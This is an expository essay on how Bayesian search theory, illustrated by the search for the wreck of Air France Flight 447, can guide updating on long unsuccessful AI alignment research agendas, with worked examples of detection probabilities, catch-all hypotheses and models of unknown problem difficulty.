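# Updating research priorities after long unsuccessful searches in alignment

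## Research agendas as searches, and what a failure does to the odds

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that reliably pursue the aims people intend them to have, including systems too capable for anyone to check all of their work. The problem has no accepted solution, and researchers are divided among several agendas. An agenda is a line of research with a target (what the researchers hope to find) and a method (how they look for it). At least two agendas have run long enough for the lack of a solution to count as serious evidence.

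Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what goals, reasoning and agency are, meant as a basis for aligning very capable AI. The organization best known for it is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal computations. Its most ambitious aim was to understand those computations nearly completely, so that people could inspect a model for dangerous goals before relying on it.

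Years without a solution should lower belief in an agenda by an amount that depends on how good the search was. People who search for sunken ships and crashed aircraft have faced the same problem for decades, and their arithmetic applies to research, though imperfectly.

### The search model

Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Searchers recovered floating debris and bodies within days, but three underwater searches in 2009 and 2010 missed the wreck. The French accident investigators then asked a group of search analysts for a probability map of the sea floor. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the map and the model behind it. A team found the wreck in April 2011, after one more week of searching.

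In the model, planners divide the sea floor into cells and give each cell j a prior p(j), the probability before the search that the wreck lies there. The priors add up to 1. Each cell also has a detection function b_j(z), the probability that z hours of searching there would find the wreck if it is there. If a plan puts z_j hours into each cell j, its chance of success is the sum of b_j(z_j) × p(j) over all the cells. Planners look for the division of hours that makes this sum largest.

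Neither ingredient came from a table of frequencies, because the same crash can't be repeated many times. For Flight 447, the team combined three scenarios, choosing the weights by judgement after talking to the investigators: a uniform distribution over a circle around the last known position (weight 0.35), a distribution based on nine earlier accidents in which pilots lost control at altitude (0.35), and a distribution obtained by tracing the drift of the recovered bodies backwards through estimated winds and currents (0.30). In retrospect, the team thought they should have treated the drift as evidence bearing on the other two scenarios rather than as a separate scenario.

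The detection probabilities also depended on judgement. Keller (2015), in *Bayesian Search for Missing Aircraft*, gives the August 2009 sonar search a detection probability of 0.9, since the bottom there was fairly flat. The figure for the earlier search for the flight recorders' acoustic beacons was 0.77 within range, based on guesses about whether the beacons had survived the crash.

Such numbers can still be useful. Keller lists two earlier successes for the method, the US submarine Scorpion in 1968 and the steamship Central America in 1988. The list is short and comes from the firm that did the work, so it is better evidence that the method can succeed than of how often it does. But *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) gives examples in which the plan that is best by the searcher's own probabilities does not have the highest true chance of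 detection.

When the model is applied to research, the cell becomes an agenda and the hours become search effort, counted in researcher-years of independent work. Calendar years are a poor measure because ten years of one person's spare time is a smaller search than two years of work by a team of twenty. Twenty people who all try the same idea also search less than twenty who try different ones. The detection probability, d, is the chance that the effort spent so far would have found the solution if the agenda contains one. An agenda's detectability is how fast d rises with effort. When detectability is low, researchers can easily miss a solution that is there.

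### Updating on a failed search

Take a single agenda and let p be the prior probability that it contains a solution. A search of it can come up empty in two ways. Either the agenda contains a solution and the researchers missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or it contains none, which has probability 1 − p. Together these make 1 − pd. The posterior p', the probability after taking the failure into account, is the share of that total in which the solution is there after all:

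p' = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Stone and colleagues used the same rule on a larger scale. They represented the wreck's possible positions with 75,000 weighted points, multiplied each point's weight by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, and rescaled the weights to add up to 1.

The odds form is easier to carry in the head. Odds are the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it isn't. After the failure, the probability that the agenda contains no solution is (1 − p)/(1 − pd). Divide p' by that, and the common denominator cancels:

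p' / (1 − p') = (1 − d) × p / (1 − p)

A failed search multiplies the odds by 1 − d, whatever the prior was.

Suppose the prior probability that an agenda contains a solution is 0.3, or odds of 3 to 7, and let d be the probability that the search would have found a solution if the agenda contained one. After a failed search, the probability falls to 0.26 if d was 0.2, to 0.18 if d was 0.5, and to 0.04 if d was 0.9. How the team feels about the failure doesn't affect the update. If d was 0.2, the right response is to go from 0.30 to 0.26 and no lower, even if the team expected a breakthrough within the year and ended it miserable.

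The same arithmetic gives the d that a claimed update requires. Someone who says a failure lowered their probability from 0.3 to 0.1 has moved from odds of 3:7 to 1:9, which requires a d of about 0.74. To justify that update, they need an argument that the effort spent would have found a real solution, if one existed, about three times in four.

Two people can agree on d and still disagree after a search fails. With d at 0.9, a critic who starts with p at 0.3 ends at 0.04, while an enthusiast who starts at 0.9 ends at 0.47, and both have updated correctly. So when people argue about a stalled agenda, it helps to find out whether they disagree about p or d. Details about who tried what, and how hard, bear mostly on d.

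The Flight 447 team ran the update four times, once for each stretch of failed searching, with each posterior becoming the prior for the next round. The first stretch was the nearly six days in which aircraft and ships saw no debris. Keller notes on her slide about it that "Negative information is still good information". In odds form the factors multiply, so two failed searches with d = 0.5 cut the odds to a quarter and reduce a prior of 0.3 to about 0.10. This holds only if the second search had a fresh chance of finding what the first one missed, so a second team with the first team's blind spots adds little. All of these calculations also assume that d is known, which is never true in research.

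### Two agendas and "neither"

With a rival agenda added, agenda A has a prior of 0.3, agenda B has 0.2, and "neither" has the remaining 0.5. We assume for now that at most one of them contains a solution. Researchers search A with d = 0.5 and find nothing, and nobody searches B.

| Possibility | Prior | Chance that the search of A fails, if this is true | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
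| Solution in A | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Solution in B | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The products add up to 0.85, the overall chance that the search would fail. Dividing each product by 0.85 gives the posteriors, which add up to 1.01 because of rounding.

B overtakes A, although nobody has learned anything about B directly. This would happen after any failed search of A with d above one third, because 0.3 × (1 − d) is then less than 0.2. But the probability of "neither" has risen by the same proportion as B's, so the probability that one of the two agendas contains a solution has dropped from 0.50 to 0.41. Moving from A to B is therefore sensible, even though the two agendas together look less promising than before.

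Land search planners call the leftover category the "rest of the world", and New Zealand's search and rescue organisation, NZSAR, advises them to eliminate as much of it as possible when they mark out the area where a missing person is most likely to be. This is practical for a lost hiker, since a car park or a river crossing may rule out most of the map. In alignment the leftover category is harder to shrink, and it combines two very different possibilities, that the solution belongs to an agenda nobody has started and that no solution exists. The failed search of A raises the probability of each by a factor of about 1.18, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

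### Where a solution differs from a wreck

The wreck of Flight 447 certainly existed, and investigators could bound its location. The aircraft sent no messages after 02:14:26, so it could not have travelled more than 40 nautical miles from its last known position. Stone and colleagues gave the circle with that radius a probability of 1. Each failed search of one part of the circle raised the probability of the other parts, and the total stayed at 1. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* includes a proof that, if a search plan is optimal at every moment according to the searcher's own beliefs, the true probability of detection approaches 1 as search time grows without limit. That is reassuring in a search for an aircraft, but nobody has identified a set of research directions that must contain an alignment solution, and if no solution exists, even an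 unlimited search will not find one.

Years of work on an agenda may also yield partial results, such as theorems, tools, or a good account of one small part of a network, and recording all of that work as a failure discards this evidence. The drifting bodies in the search for Flight 447 were similar evidence, since they gave some information about where the wreck lay. Counting partial results requires estimating how much more often they would turn up if the agenda did contain a solution. Suppose that, among searches that don't find a solution, such results are twice as common when there is one to find. They then double the odds, which exactly cancels a failed search with d = 0.5. If they are equally common either way, they don't change the odds, however impressive they are as research. The formula also doesn't account for false finds, and researchers can mistake a flawed proposal for a solution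 more easily than a sonar operator can mistake a rock for an airliner.

A wreck lies in one place, but several agendas might each contain a solution. B's rise from 0.20 to 0.24 depended entirely on assuming that at most one agenda does. If the chances for A and B are independent, B stays at 0.20, still above A's 0.18. If the two agendas share a doubtful premise, A's failure could lower B's chances too.

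These differences add terms to the calculation but don't change its general form. A deeper difficulty is that researchers invent agendas during the search, often in response to what went wrong with earlier ones. The sea floor doesn't change, so planners could draw every cell before the first ship sailed.

### Hypotheses that nobody has listed

That difficulty is one instance of a general objection to treating science as updating. Bayes' rule, which underlies the formulas above, shifts probability among hypotheses already on a list. Much of the work in science is thinking of hypotheses no one has yet proposed, and the rule doesn't help with that. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, quote the physicist Pierre Duhem, who in 1906 considered the rival accounts of light as particles and as waves and asked whether anyone could dare to declare every other account unimaginable.

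Their own example is a food inspector who orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She considers two hypotheses. In a careful kitchen each dish has a 1% chance of infection, and in a careless one 20%. All five tests are positive. If she began with equal priors, she should now think the careless kitchen more than three million times as probable as the careful one. But even a careless kitchen had only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of producing five positives. Contaminated test strips would explain the result, but because that hypothesis was not on her list, she had in effect given it a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

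The same thing can happen to a research field. If researchers listed only A and B, with prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the failed search of A would raise the probability of B to 0.57. In the table above, where "neither" had half the prior probability, B ended at 0.24.

The usual reply is to reserve some probability for "none of the above", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. The idea goes back at least to Abner Shimony in 1970. When someone formulates a new hypothesis, its probability comes out of the catch-all, and the probabilities of the older hypotheses stay the same. The probability of a new agenda C would come out of the 0.59 for "neither", leaving A at 0.18 and B at 0.24.

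This answers the charge that a Bayesian has no room for new ideas, but it leaves open how large the reserve should be. Wenmackers and Romeijn decline to give it a number and carry it through the equations as an unknown. A catch-all is only the denial of every listed hypothesis, so they think there is no basis for giving it a prior or for working out how probable it makes the evidence. The listed hypotheses can still be compared with each other. If A began ahead of B by 3 to 2, then after the failed search it trails by 3 to 4, whatever the size of the reserve. But their absolute probabilities depend on the reserve. B would end at 0.49 with a reserve of 0.1, and at 0.04 with a reserve of 0.9. So the search model can rank A and B without a figure for the reserve, but it cannot show whether either is worth spending a career on.

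There is a case for being more willing to state the number. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, collects the arguments against catch-alls, including the philosopher Wesley Salmon's complaint of their "utter intractability", and replies that people can know a good deal about a catch-all without knowing what is in it. Someone who receives a wrapped book from a friend devoted to experimental literature has good reason to expect neither a novel nor a volume of poems. A physicist who knows how many successful theories her predecessors later abandoned has some reason to expect that today's will be abandoned too. Ordinary hypotheses can also be just as hard to assess.

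This seems right, but it helps the physicist more than the alignment researcher, because physics has a long record of replaced theories to generalise from. Alignment has no solved cases, so it would be hard to defend a reserve of 0.5 against someone who preferred 0.2 or 0.8. No one can assign researchers to the catch-all either, because it has no target or method.

It is also unclear how the odds should change when a new agenda arrives. Wenmackers and Romeijn keep the probability ratios among the old hypotheses fixed, but de Canson notes that several other philosophers reject this rule. Someone might reject it for research agendas because the insight that produces C could also expose a flaw in A that B does not share.

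If the true hypothesis is on an ordinary Bayesian learner's list, the learner's predictions are guaranteed to eventually match it. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that the Wenmackers and Romeijn scheme loses this guarantee, and gives a modified scheme that keeps a version of it. The danger is that people can tailor new hypotheses to data they already have. Someone can always devise a new agenda under which every past failure was to be expected. If each such agenda gets full credit for fitting those failures, they never count against the practice of devising new agendas this way.

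## Telling an absent solution from an ineffective search

A failed search is evidence about the detection probability, d, as well as about whether a solution exists. If researchers work on an agenda for ten years and find nothing, the agenda may contain no solution, or their method may have been unable to find one. Either would produce the same empty result, so the failure alone can't distinguish them. It is strong evidence only against the combination of a solution that exists and a method that is good at finding it. How the remaining probability divides depends on the prior joint distribution, meaning the probabilities people assigned beforehand to each combination of whether a solution exists and whether the method could find it.

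The searchers for Flight 447 had an easier version of the problem because they knew there was a wreck. After each failed search, they still had to judge how likely it was that they had looked in the wrong place rather than missed the wreck.

### Four failed searches for Flight 447

The first failure was the surface search, which found no debris for nearly six days. This was evidence about the wreck's location because debris from each possible crash site should have drifted through a particular area over the following days. For each weighted point in their map, Stone and colleagues simulated debris drifting with the estimated winds and currents and checked which flights had passed near it. US Coast Guard tables gave the chance that an aircrew would miss a four-man raft, which is roughly the size of the galley section found on the sixth day. Multiplying these chances over all the flights gave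 each point a probability q that the search would have missed its debris.

The team doubted the result because almost six days without a sighting seemed too unlikely on these assumptions. They therefore assigned a probability of 0.7 to the search having been ineffective "for reasons unknown to us". The chance of missing the debris from a given point became 0.7 + 0.3q. At a point where q was 0.1, the failed search now reduced the weight to 0.73 of its previous value, rather than to a tenth.

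The 0.7 seems to partly reflect the search's failure. If planners gave the search a 0.2 chance of being ineffective before it began, and thought an effective search would find debris nine times in ten, then after the failure they should put the chance that it was ineffective at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.71. So 0.7 is a reasonable estimate after the failure, but the weights on the map should use the probability from before the search, because using 0.7 would count the failure twice.

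*Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447* (2019) gives a different reason for the same 70/30 split. Stone, Keller and colleagues gave 70% of the weight to a map that ignored both the surface search and the drift of the bodies, and 30% to one that included them, because they had little confidence in the estimates of the currents. Their doubt was therefore about where the debris had floated, whereas the other account doesn't specify the reason. BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012), the French accident investigators' own history of the search, gives grounds for more than one doubt. One aircrew reported visibility down to two nautical miles on the second day, and the first aircraft on the scene dropped no buoys to measure the currents.

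The second failed search was underwater. Each of the two flight recorders had a beacon that should have emitted sound pulses for about 40 days after contact with water. From 10 June to 10 July, two ships towed US Navy hydrophones (underwater microphones) along the flight path without detecting either beacon. The team estimated that the hydrophones had a 0.9 chance of detecting a working beacon within 1,730 metres to either side. This was the highest probability they allowed for any sensor, because manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic. They also gave each beacon a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash.

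If the beacons survive or fail independently, both work with probability 0.64 and exactly one works with probability 0.32. Two working beacons give a 0.99 chance of detection and one gives 0.9, so the overall chance is 0.64 × 0.99 + 0.32 × 0.9, or 0.92. If a crash destroys either both or neither, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. The beacons sat close together, so the crash may have affected both the same way, but the team couldn't tell. They weighted the first figure 0.25 and the second 0.75, which gave the 0.77 they used.

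Accounts of where the 0.8 came from differ. Stone and colleagues attribute it to survival data from earlier crashes, while the *Search Analysis* cites the condition of the recovered wreckage and discussions with the BEA. *In Search of Air France Flight 447* (Stone, 2011) says that data from past crashes made it very unlikely that both beacons had failed, and that the team allowed for this "in spite of this evidence". On that account, the 0.8, which determined how much weight to give the failure to detect the beacons, was a hunch that went against the crash data.

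Two sonar searches followed. In August 2009 a French ship covered 1,230 square kilometres south of the last known position, an area chosen partly because the hydrophones hadn't covered it. In April and May 2010 two teams covered nearly 6,300 square kilometres, starting with a rectangle that a group of oceanographers had marked out by tracing the drift of debris and bodies backwards. The group gave the rectangle a 95% chance of containing the wreck. Neither search found the wreck, and Stone and colleagues set the detection probability at 0.9 for both.

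The 2010 failure shows that a bad prior can mislead even after a good search. Someone who accepted the 95% prior and the 0.9 detection probability should still have given the rectangle a probability of 0.66 after the sonar found nothing there, but the wreck lay outside it. The error came from the oceanographers being too sure of the currents, not from the sonar or Bayes' rule.

The team estimated that the three phases of underwater searching together had a 0.58 chance of finding the wreck, so their failure was not very surprising. If both beacons were dead, the chance was only 0.29. The main map allowed for dead beacons through the 0.77, but the team doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map that left out the beacon search.

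The BEA planned the next search from the centre of the 40-nautical-mile circle outwards. It left out areas that sonar had already covered but included those that only the hydrophones had covered. Underwater vehicles began searching on 25 March 2011. On 2 April their sonar data showed a cluster of echoes about 600 by 200 metres, and photographs taken the next day showed an engine and landing gear. The wreck was about 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position, in a high-probability area of the dead-beacon map and in water that the hydrophones had covered thoroughly. The successful search cost about €4 million, while the three failed underwater searches had cost €21 million.

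Underwater robots then recovered one beacon, still attached to the cockpit voice recorder, but the other was never found. Stone and colleagues report that the recovered beacon gave no signal when the BEA connected it to a fully charged battery, and they conclude that the crash had damaged it. The BEA is more cautious. It describes the signal as "not nominal" and the test as inconclusive, because the beacon had been on the sea floor for almost two years and nobody could tell what state it was in just after the crash. An account published by ISASI, the International Society of Air Safety Investigators, adds that some of the damage may have been chemical. Dead beacons remain the most likely explanation, but even after finding the wreck and testing a beacon, investigators could not establish for certain why the search had missed the wreck.

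### What a joint distribution would have changed

Stone and colleagues concluded that they should have computed a joint distribution over beacon failure and wreck location instead of drawing two maps, and based the next search on the resulting location probabilities.

Their published figures are enough to sketch one. Before the search, the chance that both beacons were dead was 0.04 if they failed independently and 0.20 if they failed together, which averages to 0.16 with the team's weights for the two cases. If the wreck lay where the hydrophones passed once within range, the chance of hearing nothing was 0.23, made up of 0.16 for dead beacons and 0.07 for working beacons that the operators missed. Silence there would therefore raise the chance that both beacons were dead from 0.16 to 0.70. If the wreck lay somewhere the hydrophones never went, silence was certain whether or not the beacons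 worked, so the chance that both were dead stayed at 0.16.

The two unknowns were unrelated until the search found nothing. After that, anyone who believed the wreck was in the covered area also had to believe that the beacons had probably failed. Averaged over the whole area and all the underwater searches, the chance that both beacons had failed rises from 0.16 to about 0.27.

For a single pass, the joint distribution gives the same location probabilities as the simple calculation with 0.77. The two differ when the same search is repeated. The BEA's reconstruction shows that a hydrophone passed the recovered beacon twice, on 22 and 23 June 2009, at straight-line distances of about 2,350 and 2,000 metres. Given the depths, the horizontal distances were roughly 1,600 and 1,050 metres, both within the assumed range. The rule that Stone and colleagues describe multiplies a point's weight by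 0.23 for each such pass, so two passes leave 0.05. But if the beacon was already dead on the first pass, the second had no chance of detecting it. When the calculation tracks whether the beacons were working, two silent passes leave about 0.17, three times as much.

In hindsight, the dead-beacon map looks better than either calculation, but only because it assigned a probability of 1 to the beacons being dead, and they probably were. If they had been working, ships following that map would have gone back over water that the hydrophones had properly cleared. Blending the possibilities doesn't guarantee a better result in a particular case either. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* shows that a plan based on one blended map can have a lower true chance of success than a blend of plans made separately for each map. The reason to use the joint distribution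 is that it keeps planners from relying entirely on one guess about their equipment.

### The same update for a research agenda

For a research agenda, it is also uncertain whether a solution exists. Suppose the probability that one exists is 0.5. The method is either strong, with d = 0.9, or weak, with d = 0.1, and each is equally likely whether or not a solution exists. Researchers search and find nothing.

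| Possibility | Prior | Chance of failure | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution exists, method strong | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.03 |
| Solution exists, method weak | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.30 |
| No solution, method strong | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| No solution, method weak | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The probability that a solution exists falls from 0.5 to 0.33. The result would be the same if d were known to be 0.5, because only the average d matters for a single search.

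The first search had a 0.25 chance of success (0.5 × 0.5). After it fails, there is a 0.033 chance that a solution exists and the method is strong, and a 0.30 chance that a solution exists and the method is weak. If a second search used the same method at the same strength, but its outcome were otherwise independent of the first, it would succeed with probability 0.033 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.1, or 0.06, about a quarter of the original chance. A new method whose strength was independently 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance, would succeed with probability 0.33 × 0.5, or 0.17.

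So the failure is stronger evidence against the method than against the existence of a solution. The probability that a solution exists fell by a third, while the method's average probability of detecting one, if it exists, fell by almost two thirds, from 0.5 to 0.18. A new method with an average detection probability above 0.18 would therefore be more likely to succeed than the old one, even if it looked much less promising than the old one did at the start.

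The table is easy to misread as showing the opposite, because the total probability that the method is strong falls only from 0.5 to 0.37, less than the fall in the probability of a solution. But much of that 0.37 comes from the third row, where there is no solution to find, so a strong method would not help a second search.

The result also depends on being very unsure about the method. If d had been either 0.6 or 0.4, the chance of a solution would still have fallen to 0.33, but a second search with the same method would have had a 0.16 chance of success, almost the same as a new method's 0.17. Researchers who already know roughly how good their method is learn mostly about the target when the method fails. The hydrophone search was nearer the other extreme because the beacons either worked or did not, so a third ship towing the same hydrophones would have added almost nothing. The sonar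 that followed counted as a new method because it didn't need a working beacon.

Repeated failure also provides only limited evidence against a solution when the search method may be incapable of finding it. If the weak method has a d of zero, the probability of a solution never falls below 0.33, however many times researchers repeat the search.

The example assumes that the existence of a solution is independent of the strength of the method, which may not be true in research. Perhaps whatever makes a solution possible, some clean structure in how minds or networks work, also makes it easy to see. Suppose the prior is 0.4 for a solution with a strong method, 0.4 for no solution with a weak one, and 0.1 for each of the other two combinations. The chance of a solution and the chance of a strong method are each still 0.5, but a failed search now lowers the chance of a solution to 0.21. Or perhaps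 any remaining solution is likely to be hard to find, because researchers would have noticed an obvious one already. Swapping the 0.4s and 0.1s represents that case, and the same failure lowers the chance only to 0.43.

Two researchers could therefore agree on how likely a solution is and how good the method is likely to be, watch the same search fail, and update to 0.21 and 0.43 without either making a mistake. Asking each for a p and a d would not reveal the disagreement. It would help to ask what they think a solution would look like and whether the current method would be likely to find it.

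### Search theory with an uncertain sensor

The operations researchers Richardson and Belkin worked out a version of this problem in *Optimal Search with Uncertain Sweep Width* (1972), which considers a search for a stationary target with a sensor whose capability is fixed but unknown. Sweep width measures that capability as the width of the strip a moving sensor effectively searches. Richardson and Belkin gave sweep width a separate gamma prior, alongside the prior for the target's location. From the two priors they derived the best search plan, the expected time to detection, and what a searcher should believe about both the location and the sensor after failing. They also worked out when to end an unsuccessful search for a target of known value.

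A simplified case shows that a failed search is weaker evidence of an absent target when the sensor's capability is uncertain. Let w be that capability, and suppose that z units of effort in the right place miss the target with probability e^(−wz). If w is known to be 1, three units of effort miss it only 5% of the time. If w is unknown and follows an exponential distribution (a special case of the gamma) with mean 1, the average chance of missing is 1/(1 + z), or 25% after three units. If the searcher starts with a 0.5 probability that the target exists, the failure lowers it to 0.05 in the first case but only to 0.20 in the second. In the second case, the searcher's estimate of w, assuming the target exists, also drops from 1 to 0.25.

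Doubt about the sensor also affects how fast a search should spread out from the most likely spot. Richardson and Belkin claimed that more doubt should slow the spread. A follow-up note, *On the Rate of Expansion of Gamma Search Plans*, corrected this claim, which holds only after the search has been failing for some time. Earlier on, more doubt should make the search spread faster. This is probably because a sensor of unknown quality might be very good, in which case a short look is enough to rule out a spot. After a long failure, the sensor is unlikely to be that good, so the ground already covered deserves another look. The model is too simple to prescribe anything for a research field, but it is a reason not to assume that researchers should look further away the longer a search has failed.

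Later work in the same tradition added the possibility that the target isn't in the search area, which is the case alignment resembles. But much of search theory still assumes that the sensor's performance is known. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, from 2026, assumes throughout that searchers have either derived the detection function correctly from physical laws or estimated it reliably from repeated tests. Searchers can test a sonar by sinking an oil drum and seeing whether it shows up. No physical law gives the detection probability of a research method, and although some methods can be tested, most agendas begin without a test.

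### Solutions not reached and solutions not recognised

A low detection probability in alignment can have two causes. Researchers may never reach the solution, because it needs mathematics that nobody has developed, or because everyone starts from the same few assumptions and the solution requires different ones. Or someone may reach it, perhaps in a paper that few people read, and the field may fail to recognise it as a solution.

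If a solution exists, the chance of finding it is d = r × c, where r is the chance of reaching it and c is the chance of recognising it once reached. Suppose one agenda has r = 0.1 and c = 1, and another has r = 0.5 and c = 0.2. Both have d = 0.1, so if the prior probability that a solution exists is 0.5, a failed search lowers it to 0.47 for either agenda, and their records of successes and failures would look the same. But after that failure, there is a 0.21 chance that somebody in the second agenda has already written the solution down without recognising it, whereas nobody in the first has reached it.

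The two agendas call for different remedies. More researchers with more varied starting points would help the first. In the second, raising r from 0.5 to 0.75 would raise d only from 0.10 to 0.15. If researchers there had a better way of judging ideas and could recognise a correct one 80% of the time, they would have about a 17% chance of finding a solution in the existing papers, before doing any new research.

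Even in the search for an airliner, Flight 447, radar may have detected debris days before anyone identified a piece of it. A French radar aircraft flew over the area daily from 3 June 2009. After ships recovered the tail fin on 7 June, the aircraft's operators replayed the recordings from the previous days and found echoes that could have been floating debris. The BEA could never confirm them because nobody had been close enough at the time to look.

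The hydrophone search has a similar gap. The BEA calculates that an operator could in theory have heard a signal for half an hour on each of the two close passes. But the equipment didn't record the raw sound, so nobody could go back and look for a faint pulse under the noise. The BEA's report calls for future systems to keep such recordings. Similarly, when researchers try an idea briefly and drop it without writing down why, nobody can reassess it when standards of judgement improve.

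Looking harder for missed signals can produce false detections that waste search time. The French submarine *Emeraude* had recorded its sonar, and in May 2010 the French Navy announced that a reanalysis had picked up two sources that sounded like beacons. The BEA diverted its search ship, which covered about 300 square kilometres from 7 to 12 May and found nothing. Further analysis disproved both detections, and the wreck was later found 40 nautical miles away.

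False alarms of this kind can easily outnumber real finds when real finds are rare. Suppose one alignment proposal in a hundred is correct, and reviewers accept 80% of correct proposals and 10% of incorrect ones. Then about 7% of the proposals they accept are correct. Wreck hunters can tolerate this because they can check each candidate with a camera within a day or so. The decisive test of an alignment proposal may be whether it works on a system too capable for people to check, and by then a mistake could do great harm. Reviewers who know this have good reason to be strict, but being strict lowers c.

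## How the length of a failed search changes the chance of success

The detection probability, d, depends on how long researchers have looked, so knowing d after 100 researcher-years is little help in estimating d after 1,000. Researchers have to assume how d grows with effort to work out what another decade of failure would mean, or how likely the next decade is to succeed. They may know how fast they would find a solution but doubt that one exists, be unsure how good their method is, or not know how much work the problem needs. Each kind of doubt has its own simple model, and the three models lead to very different conclusions about long failures.

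### A known success rate

Suppose that, if an agenda contains a solution, every researcher-year has the same small chance of finding it, whatever happened in earlier years. Call the rate λ. The chance that t researcher-years all miss the solution is e^(−λt), so d = 1 − e^(−λt). Putting this d into the formula for a failed search gives

p' = p·e^(−λt) / (1 − p + p·e^(−λt))

Each researcher-year of failure cuts the odds by the same proportion. With λ at 0.01, the odds halve every 69 researcher-years. A prior of 0.5 falls to 0.27 after 100 researcher-years and to 0.00005 after 1,000.

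That last figure depends on λ being right. If the true rate were 0.001, then 1,000 researcher-years of failure would only justify lowering the probability from 0.5 to 0.27. So the model suits a search whose method has found the same kind of target often enough for people to measure its success rate. A drug company that has screened thousands of compounds, for example, knows roughly how often a screen finds something. No alignment agenda has yet produced a solution, so nobody has measured λ for one.

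### An unknown success rate

The natural repair is to treat λ as uncertain too. The gamma prior that Richardson and Belkin used for sensors also works here. It gives each possible rate a weight proportional to λ^(a−1)·e^(−bλ), and its mean is a/b. After t researcher-years of failure, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by e^(−λt), the chance that a search with that rate would have failed. The result is proportional to λ^(a−1)·e^(−(b+t)λ), which is the same kind of distribution with b + t in place of b. The expected rate is therefore

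a / (b + t)

The update is equivalent to starting with a record of *a* successes in *b* researcher-years and adding *t* researcher-years without a success. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 100, the expected success rate starts at 0.01 per researcher-year, then falls to 0.005 after 100 researcher-years without a success and to 0.0009 after 1,000. This assumes that a solution exists, so failure lowers only the estimate of how well the method works.

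The formula is closely related to Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened s times in n trials, and every value of its underlying chance was equally likely beforehand, the rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that it happens on the next trial. After n failures and no successes, that probability is 1/(n + 2).

The gamma prior gives Laplace's rule of succession when a and b are both 1 and each researcher-year counts as one trial. A trial fails with probability e^(−λ), and this prior makes every value of e^(−λ) between 0 and 1 equally likely, as Laplace assumed. After t failed researcher-years, the chance that the next s also fail is ((b + t)/(b + t + s))^a. With a, b and s all equal to 1, the chance that the next researcher-year succeeds is 1 − (t + 1)/(t + 2), or 1/(t + 2). After 100 failed researcher-years, it is 1 in 102.

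Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however long a trial is, so the chance of a solution in the first researcher-year is 50% if trials are counted in years, but the chance on the first day is already 50% if they are counted in days. The choice of unit matters little after a long failed search. After 100 researcher-years without success, the chance of success in the next researcher-year is 0.98% counting in years and 0.99% counting in days.

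The choice of a matters for much longer. Once t is large compared with b, the chance that the next doubling of effort succeeds stays near 1 − 2^(−a), however long the search has failed. That is 50% if a is 1 and 13% if a is 0.2. Researchers would have to estimate a from the records of comparable methods, including some that worked. The model also assumes that the quality of the method stays fixed, so researchers are no better informed in the hundredth year than in the first. That is reasonable for a ship towing the same hydrophone, but less so for mathematicians who build on each other's theorems.

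### An unknown amount of work

In the third model, effort accumulates. A problem has a difficulty D, and researchers solve it once their total effort reaches D. They don't know D, even to within a factor of ten. Owen Cotton-Barratt set out this model in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* and in a 2014 Oxford lecture, *Prioritising under uncertainty*. His examples include economical fusion power, the Goldbach conjecture (an unproved claim about prime numbers), and writing down a concrete description of human values.

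Cotton-Barratt proposes spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, which statisticians call a log-uniform distribution. Difficulty is then as likely to lie between 10 and 100 researcher-years as between 1,000 and 10,000. Let x be the smallest possible difficulty and M the greatest. The chance that D lies between z and kz is ln k / ln(M/x), and the chance that it is greater than z is ln(M/z) / ln(M/x). After z researcher-years have failed, D must be greater than z, so dividing the first expression by the second gives the chance that researchers succeed before total effort reaches kz:

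ln k / ln(M/z)

The smallest difficulty, x, has cancelled out. Suppose M is 100,000 researcher-years. After 100 researcher-years without success, the next 100 double the total, so k is 2 and the chance of success is 0.69/6.91, or 10%. After 1,000, the next 100 raise the total by only a tenth, so the chance is 0.095/4.61, or 2%. Doubling the total at that point would give a 15% chance, but it would take another 1,000 researcher-years.

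After a long failed search, the chance of success is lower for each further researcher-year but higher for each further doubling of the total effort. The rise from 10% to 15% comes from assuming that a solution certainly exists and takes at most M researcher-years, so it isn't a reason for optimism. As the search continues, the remaining probability is confined to a smaller range, and by 50,000 researcher-years the next doubling would be certain to succeed. Early in the search, the result isn't very sensitive to M. If M were a hundred times larger, the chance for the doubling after 100 researcher-years would fall from 10% to 6%.

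Cotton-Barratt's test for whether people are ignorant enough to use this model is that no tenfold range of difficulty should have more than about a 30% chance of containing D. He applies it to beliefs held before any work. If difficulties run from 1 to 100,000 researcher-years, there are five such ranges with a 20% chance each, which passes the test. After 100 researcher-years of failure, only three ranges are left, with a 33% chance each, so failure alone has narrowed people's beliefs enough to put each range slightly above the limit.

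He also describes cases where the flat distribution is wrong from the start. A problem may include a slog of known length that must be finished before any solution is possible. Or there may be a slow method that is sure to work, which puts a spike of probability at the amount of resources it needs. People can also often see that success isn't imminent; nobody expects the next $100 to solve fusion today, for example. He argues that this matters little for deciding whether extra resources are worthwhile, because their effect comes mostly later. He is also wary of partial progress, since one sub-question may hold nearly all the difficulty, so that solving the others brings the answer only slightly closer.

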